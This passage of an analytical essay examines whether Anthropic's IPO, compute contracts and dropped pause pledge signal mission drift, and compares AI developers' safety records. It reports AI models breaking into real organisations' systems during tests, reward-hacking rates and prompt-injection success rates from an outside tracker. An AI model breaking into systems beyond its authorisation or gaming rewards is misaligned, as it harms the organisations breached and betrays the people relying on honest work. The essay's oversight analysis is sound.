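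The founders' incentives thus matter more than the investors'. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million. Amodei's sale was only about 1.4% of his holding, too little by Stein's reasoning to make him worry much about the current share price. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei's remaining shares were worth about $22 billion at the late November price, so he would keep more than $4 billion. The pledge reduces his personal gain from a higher share price, although his chosen causes would gain more.

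None of this limits the appeal of power, because the Class F share gives the founders control whether or not they keep their own shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was its 2023 pledge to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards it must have to how dangerous its models could be. A new version of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version instead requires Anthropic to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

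Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time that it would not have helped anyone for the company to stop on its own while competitors continued. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt rules similar to its own, but too few did.

This argument depends on how likely Anthropic is to lose its lead if it pauses. Suppose its next model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, which a pause would reduce to 1%, while a less careful rival's model would carry a 4% risk. Suppose also that only the leading model matters. If pausing would certainly put the rival ahead, the risk rises from 2% to 4% and Anthropic should carry on. If the chance of that is only 10%, the risk falls to 1.3% and it should pause. The two choices are equally risky when the chance is one in three.

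Anthropic makes this estimate itself, and billions of dollars for the company depend on a high answer. An unconditional pledge would have kept it from making the estimate under pressure. The company knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so it could have foreseen the problem. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time he was worried that danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

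The timing is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it. Twelve days before the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The investors put in that money while the old pledge was in force, which makes it less likely that they required its removal. But the new policy made a long and expensive pause less likely, and expected rewards can influence a board as much as past ones. Anthropic consults the trust on changes to the policy, so the trust, which is meant to prevent drift, either accepted this change or could not stop it.

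Weakening the policy is better evidence of drift than rewording a mission statement would be, because the old policy specified something Anthropic would have to give up. It is weaker evidence than releasing a model that Anthropic would have held back under the old policy would be.

### Computing contracts

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. The final prospectus lists a total of $900.9 billion in contractual obligations, most of them for computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The largest include $161 billion for equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom, at least $121 billion for Google and at least $110 billion for Amazon.

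Anthropic owes about $71 billion of these contract payments in the year after September 2026, and a total of $452 billion by the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments average about $117 billion a year. Its annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, so sales have to keep growing quickly to cover the payments.

This could make safety more expensive. A company that rents a data centre usually pays for it whether or not it is training a model. At $71 billion a year, a pause that left a quarter of the capacity idle would waste about $1.5 billion a month, in addition to any lost sales. Anthropic could use the idle computers for safety research, but that would not cover the rent.

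Anthropic defends its spending much as OpenAI does, as necessary to stay at the frontier. Veja's *Ações da Anthropic acumulam queda de 15,7% desde a estreia* reports that Anthropic can cancel part of its contracts with suppliers under certain conditions, such as a supplier failing to get financing or regulatory approval. Anthropic also has several suppliers, so none has as much leverage over it as a sole supplier would. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic as well as selling to it, but its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

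Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* reports that the listing left Anthropic with around $250 billion in cash. Without any revenue, that would cover the contracts for about two and a half years, though not wages or other costs. Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was only about $1.3 billion. It could therefore afford a pause of several months more easily than most start-ups, and lack of money would be a weak reason to refuse one in the next year or two.

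Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic has long warned that such self-improvement could be dangerous. It may be right that somebody will do it anyway, but the plan gives it a commercial reason to hurry the work it thinks needs the most care.

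### Resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people there, including himself, to let their values govern their actions. In September another researcher, Jacob Coxon, left and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he gave up money by leaving before his shares had vested, which is some evidence that his concern was sincere.

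These departures are limited evidence about Anthropic's conduct. Sharma's letter described pressure without naming a decision the company got wrong, and Coxon's warning was about AI in general. A growing company always loses some people, and those who leave quietly for a better salary don't make the news. To detect selection, we would need to know whether the employees who worry most about safety leave more often than others, and whether Anthropic replaces them with people who are equally worried.

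On the day of the listing, Amodei partly answered such worries by saying that Anthropic's staff would have to spend even more effort "double- and triple-checking" that its systems were safe. Anthropic could make this promise measurable by publishing the share of its staff and computing power that goes to safety each year.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The best evidence that Anthropic's principles can constrain it is its refusal, in early 2026, of the Pentagon's demand for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that the company could not in good conscience agree. He argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision.

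The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

Anthropic sued the government in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings covered only what could happen while the lawsuits continued, so neither settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

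Most organisations cannot produce a dated offer that they turned down, and this comes close to one. The contract was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company with billions in sales. The supply-chain label was a much bigger threat, and Anthropic told the court that it could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic kept its limits even after the government applied the label.

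Sceptics can point out that the refusal also brought rewards. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States that weekend, and many of the engineers Anthropic wants to hire presumably approved. Anthropic may not have expected this, though, and no sensible company would start a dispute with the American government for publicity. A more serious limitation is that the dispute was about how a customer may use Claude, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would hold back a more powerful model when competitors are catching up.

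### Pauses and outside evaluators

Anthropic slowed part of its work in the summer of 2026, after it had dropped the pledge. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, had paused the riskier environments in which its models learn by trial and reward.

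This shows that Anthropic can pause without a rule that forces it to. Like OpenAI, though, it had strong selfish reasons to pause, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits and regulation a few months before it sold shares to the public. The pause was also partial. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, the day after describing these measures.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators. Mowshowitz observes that the company will not slow the frontier alone, and that the prospectus treats the other measures as steps the whole industry must take together.

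Anthropic gives the same reason it gave for changing its scaling policy. A critic could answer that Anthropic has chosen the least demanding of the three steps. On-site evaluators make it much harder to conceal a danger and could badly embarrass the company, so accepting them is a meaningful step. But a company that disagrees with its evaluators can still release a model unless it has also promised to wait.

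### The listing

Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest on record. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for the company. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. They first closed below the offer price on 24 November, at $81.91, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. By 27 November they had recovered to about $92, according to Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026).

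In a message that day, quoted by the Hindustan Times, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Taken literally, this commits Anthropic to waiting whatever its competitors do, a commitment it removed from its scaling policy nine months earlier. If that policy still governs what Anthropic does, the promise is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic could remove the doubt by writing the promise into the policy.

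Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to look like a normal company. Neither the warning nor the playing down is strong evidence of what Anthropic will do, because companies warn investors about almost everything to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they also try to make their shares attractive. But investors who bought shares after reading the warning will find it harder to complain if Anthropic delays a model.

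The Financial Times concluded, in an analysis cited by Mint, that a weak share price may not change management's priorities much, because Anthropic has already raised so much money and investors have so few votes. Others expect pressure to grow. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, writes that shareholders will watch for progress toward a business that no longer needs to keep raising capital.

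Investors will also watch annualised revenue, which Anthropic calculates in a way that makes it unusually sensitive to recent usage. Infobae reports that the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscriptions. If a delayed release reduced usage charges by $500 million over those 28 days, the published figure would be $6.5 billion lower. Managers who care about that figure therefore have a reason to avoid even a short delay just before reporting it, though they could avoid this problem by reporting revenue for the whole quarter.

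Going public may help the mission in one respect. Gadinis expects investors to ask many questions, and expects Anthropic to answer them because the law requires it and because it wants their trust. Quarterly accounts could reveal changes in spending that a private company would not disclose, but they will reveal neglect of safety only if Anthropic reports safety spending separately.

It is too soon to measure how the share price has affected Anthropic's conduct. By 27 November the shares had traded for only six days, and the large swings came partly from a wider fall in technology shares. The studies of other companies that went public needed years of data. Researchers could copy the study of vesting shares and check whether Anthropic releases models sooner, or cuts testing short more often, just before the preset dates on which insiders may sell. On one such date, 15 December 2026, another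 303 million insider shares were due to become free for sale. A single company has few of these dates and releases few models, so even this comparison would take years.

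## Comparisons across AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened safety promises while they were raising large sums, but their histories alone aren't enough to establish that the money was the cause. If companies without a humanitarian mission did the same at the same time, the cause is more likely to be common to the industry than specific to OpenAI or Anthropic. The cause could still be a reward, such as the revenue that goes to whoever has the best model.

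### Compliance with the White House commitments

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how far they had complied. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

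OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average was 53%. The two companies with a mission scored highest, but OpenAI beat Google by only two indicators out of 30. That gap means little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on 24% of their decisions (random guessing would have led to disagreement on about half). Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, scored 37%, though Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024.

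The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, but a company with excellent security that it keeps secret would also score zero. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company that markets itself as responsible has an extra reason to publish such steps, so the method may make OpenAI and Anthropic look better than they are. Even so, only Google and Inflection published enough to earn the point for empowering their safety teams.

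### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. For five of the companies, the table compares their latest scores with those in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

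| Developer | Legal form | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Benefit corporation until May 2024 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The two developers with a mission again took the top two places, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind was much smaller than the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. All nine developers did badly on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+. This category concerns plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

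According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. All four also once banned military uses of their models but now seek defence work. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work in particular, despite the two limits it defended against the Pentagon.

Ordinary companies also weakened their safety promises, so the retreat doesn't need an explanation specific to OpenAI or Anthropic. Weakening a promise still counts as drift if the promise served the company's purpose, even when other companies do the same. Google DeepMind and Meta are also imperfect comparisons, because they published their safety frameworks after Anthropic and OpenAI did and may have copied those companies both in making promises and in weakening them.

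A company can drop an important promise with little effect on its average score. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge between the two editions, and its score fell by only 0.01, though the reviewers want the pledge restored. Meta's score rose as it published a fuller safety framework. Four other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also published or updated theirs as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, so the law may be part of the reason. The panel includes founders of campaign groups, who may grade harshly, but that would lower every company's score more than it would change the ranking. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

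### What company researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. To see which risks researchers write about, the team searched titles and abstracts for terms for high-risk uses and for harms that appear once people are using a product. Only about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers covered any of these subjects. The table shows four of the subjects, with each paper's count divided among its authors' institutions.

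| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have a commercial reason not to publicise harm from their own products. The figures only partly fit that argument. Companies published relatively more about errors, which annoy paying customers, and less about misinformation, which mostly harms other people. But universities, which had no chatbot to sell, paid as little attention to flattery and persuasion as companies did. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, at 16% compared with 12% for universities.

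A count of published papers leaves out what companies study privately. The researchers also excluded system cards, the reports in which developers describe safety tests on a new model, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. Their figures for these subjects combine all five companies, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI differ from the rest. The researchers blame a preoccupation with existential risk as well as commerce. For Anthropic, at least, that preoccupation is closer to following its mission than drifting from it, because its founders started the company in response to the danger of advanced AI.

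### How the models behave

In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, compared with 51% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 63% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers compromised two Gemini 4 models about 2.4% of the time, and Anthropic's models did nearly as well.

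These measures describe the product's conduct rather than the company's. Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, so comparing it with OpenAI's best is a little unfair. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google is the closest precedent for Anthropic's listing. In a letter to investors before Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, promised to do good for the world even if it meant forgoing some short-term gains. They kept shares with ten votes each and still have about half the votes. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in China and largely lost that market, which suggests that its principles could constrain it at the time.

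In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Google's founders had enough votes to stop investors from forcing the change, but founder control did not keep the company to its pledge.

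DeepMind's history shows how hard it is to add a mission safeguard once a company has been sold. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks. DeepMind had been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and relied on Google for money and computers, so it had little to bargain with. The Future of Life Institute says it is still unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

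Meta is less of an ordinary company than it seems, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and told investors in 2012 that he had built Facebook to accomplish a social mission. Its treatment of staff who speak out shows the gap between what a company discloses and what it does. The institute's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta.

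Elon Musk's xAI registered as an ordinary company in Nevada in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment. It gave up that status in May 2024, the same month it announced raising $6 billion. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still describing itself as a benefit corporation in May 2025, in a court case involving OpenAI. xAI's stated commitments clearly drifted, but there is no good evidence that its conduct changed when its status did. The status may never have constrained xAI, which would also explain why the company could drop it so quietly.

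### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Most mission safeguards restrain shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI developers have guarded against the wrong people. It builds on a 2017 theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how listed companies come to act less ethically. Suppose a bidder offers $110 for each $100 share in a clean company and plans to profit by polluting. A shareholder might give up the extra $10 to prevent the pollution if her vote decided the matter. But she has one vote among millions, so she takes the money. Boards know this and may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep bidders away.

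The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. But start-ups have little cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay skilled staff, and sometimes suppliers of computing, in shares. The chapter calls these people and companies "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as a shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

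An engineer who receives only a salary gains little from a risky release and could lose her job if it goes wrong. If she also owns $4 million of shares, and the release has a 60% chance of doubling their value and a 40% chance of halving it, she gains $1.6 million on average. That figure excludes any harm to people outside the company.

The chapter's main evidence is the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The staff who threatened to leave had a lot to lose, because the value of OpenAI's shares had nearly tripled in about a year. But they may also have trusted Altman, or resented a board that barely explained itself. The chapter describes its account as speculation. The account would be stronger if there were evidence that staff with large shareholdings were keener to bring Altman back than recent recruits with few shares.

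Google's history counts against the simple form of the theory, because people who own shares evidently don't always put the share price first. Google has long paid its staff partly in shares, yet in 2018 they used their influence to end a military contract. In early 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged both companies to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

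But those contracts were small for companies of that size, so refusing them would hardly have affected the value of anyone's shares, whereas the dismissal threatened most of what OpenAI's staff had earned in shares. Both kinds of case are consistent with a narrower claim, that staff defend the mission unless doing so puts a large amount of their own money at risk, in which case they protect their shares. One crisis isn't enough to establish that, and the employees who signed the letter may not be typical of their colleagues.

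The argument about suppliers depends less on whether they own shares. A chip maker that is paid only in cash still wants an AI developer to keep growing and ordering more chips. Microsoft's influence in 2023 came largely from its servers and its ability to hire OpenAI's staff at once, both of which it would have had without owning any of OpenAI. Owning shares gives a supplier a further reason to use its influence.

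*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving staff more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer after an accident. But safety is hard to measure, and shares that vest after three years would not restrain someone whose work becomes dangerous in ten. A company could also pay staff in cash, borrowed through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. According to the chapter, it is doubtful that enough lenders would accept those terms. The chapter also treats ordinary shareholders as almost no threat, which was reasonable while OpenAI and Anthropic were both private but is less so now that Anthropic's shares trade every day.

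### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list made that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), contains 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

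Many signatories presumably own shares whose value depends on fast progress, so the letter is evidence that they also care about something else. It is weak evidence of what they would give up, because they asked for the means to slow everyone down later without demanding that their own employer do so now. A general slowdown might not reduce the value of their shares relative to a rival's. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the aim, which suggests that signing carried little risk there. Still, nearly a quarter of the first signatories chose to be anonymous, so some may have expected trouble at work.

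The number who did not sign is hard to interpret, because those people may have disagreed, worried about their careers or never seen the letter. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would be more informative, especially if it asked how much of their pay they would give up for a six-month delay.

### How AI developers compare with earlier cases

AI developers need far more capital than the other organisations that tried to bind themselves to a mission. Patagonia needed no investors, and Compartamos could grow largely from its own profits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all weakened their safety pledges. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI from advertising, so dependence on investors is probably not the main reason.

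Rivalry fits that pattern better. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation much like Stein's model of earnings, in which every company would gain from mutual restraint but each fears being the only one to show it. The refugee camps at Goma are a closer parallel, because an aid group that threatened to leave knew that another would take its contract. Similarly, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that OpenAI and Google were negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had refused. The employees who objected wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Reward could still be a cause, since companies compete so hard partly because the winner stands to earn so much.

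AI researchers are scarce enough that they can find another job within days, so their employer has to take their views seriously. Nurses in a nursing home rarely have this power. It could protect the mission, because a developer that abandoned it might lose the people it most needs. But when Anthropic's founders used this freedom to leave OpenAI, OpenAI lost some of the people most worried about safety there. Researchers who can change jobs easily may therefore sort themselves between companies without making any particular company safer.

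Harm from AI can be much harder to detect than harm in a hospital, where researchers could count infections and deaths after a change of ownership. Suppose a developer's cuts to safety raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2% a year. The chance of going ten years without one would fall only from 90% to 82%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether the cuts were reckless. Smaller incidents provide earlier warning, but companies often discover them first and control most of the evidence.

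Outside judges are therefore more important for AI than for hospitals, but some of them may depend on the companies they judge. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* claims that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety organisations, and that this discourages criticism. That overstates their share, because other large donors, such as Coefficient Giving, also fund the field. The center also led a public statement against Anthropic, so it isn't neutral. But organisations hoping for money that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away do have a reason to soften their criticism of the company.

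Customers may pay for some kinds of safety. A business that lets an AI agent read its email doesn't want a stranger to hijack the agent, and a programmer doesn't want a model that cheats on tests. A developer can earn more by preventing these problems, so revenue and the mission support each other, as in the bottom row of the multitask table. Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop someone else from making a weapon, and may be irritated when those safeguards block a harmless request. The tracker's results partly fit this distinction. The best models were very good at resisting prompt injection, but safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Those safeguards may be harder to build, but developers also have less financial reason to keep improving them.
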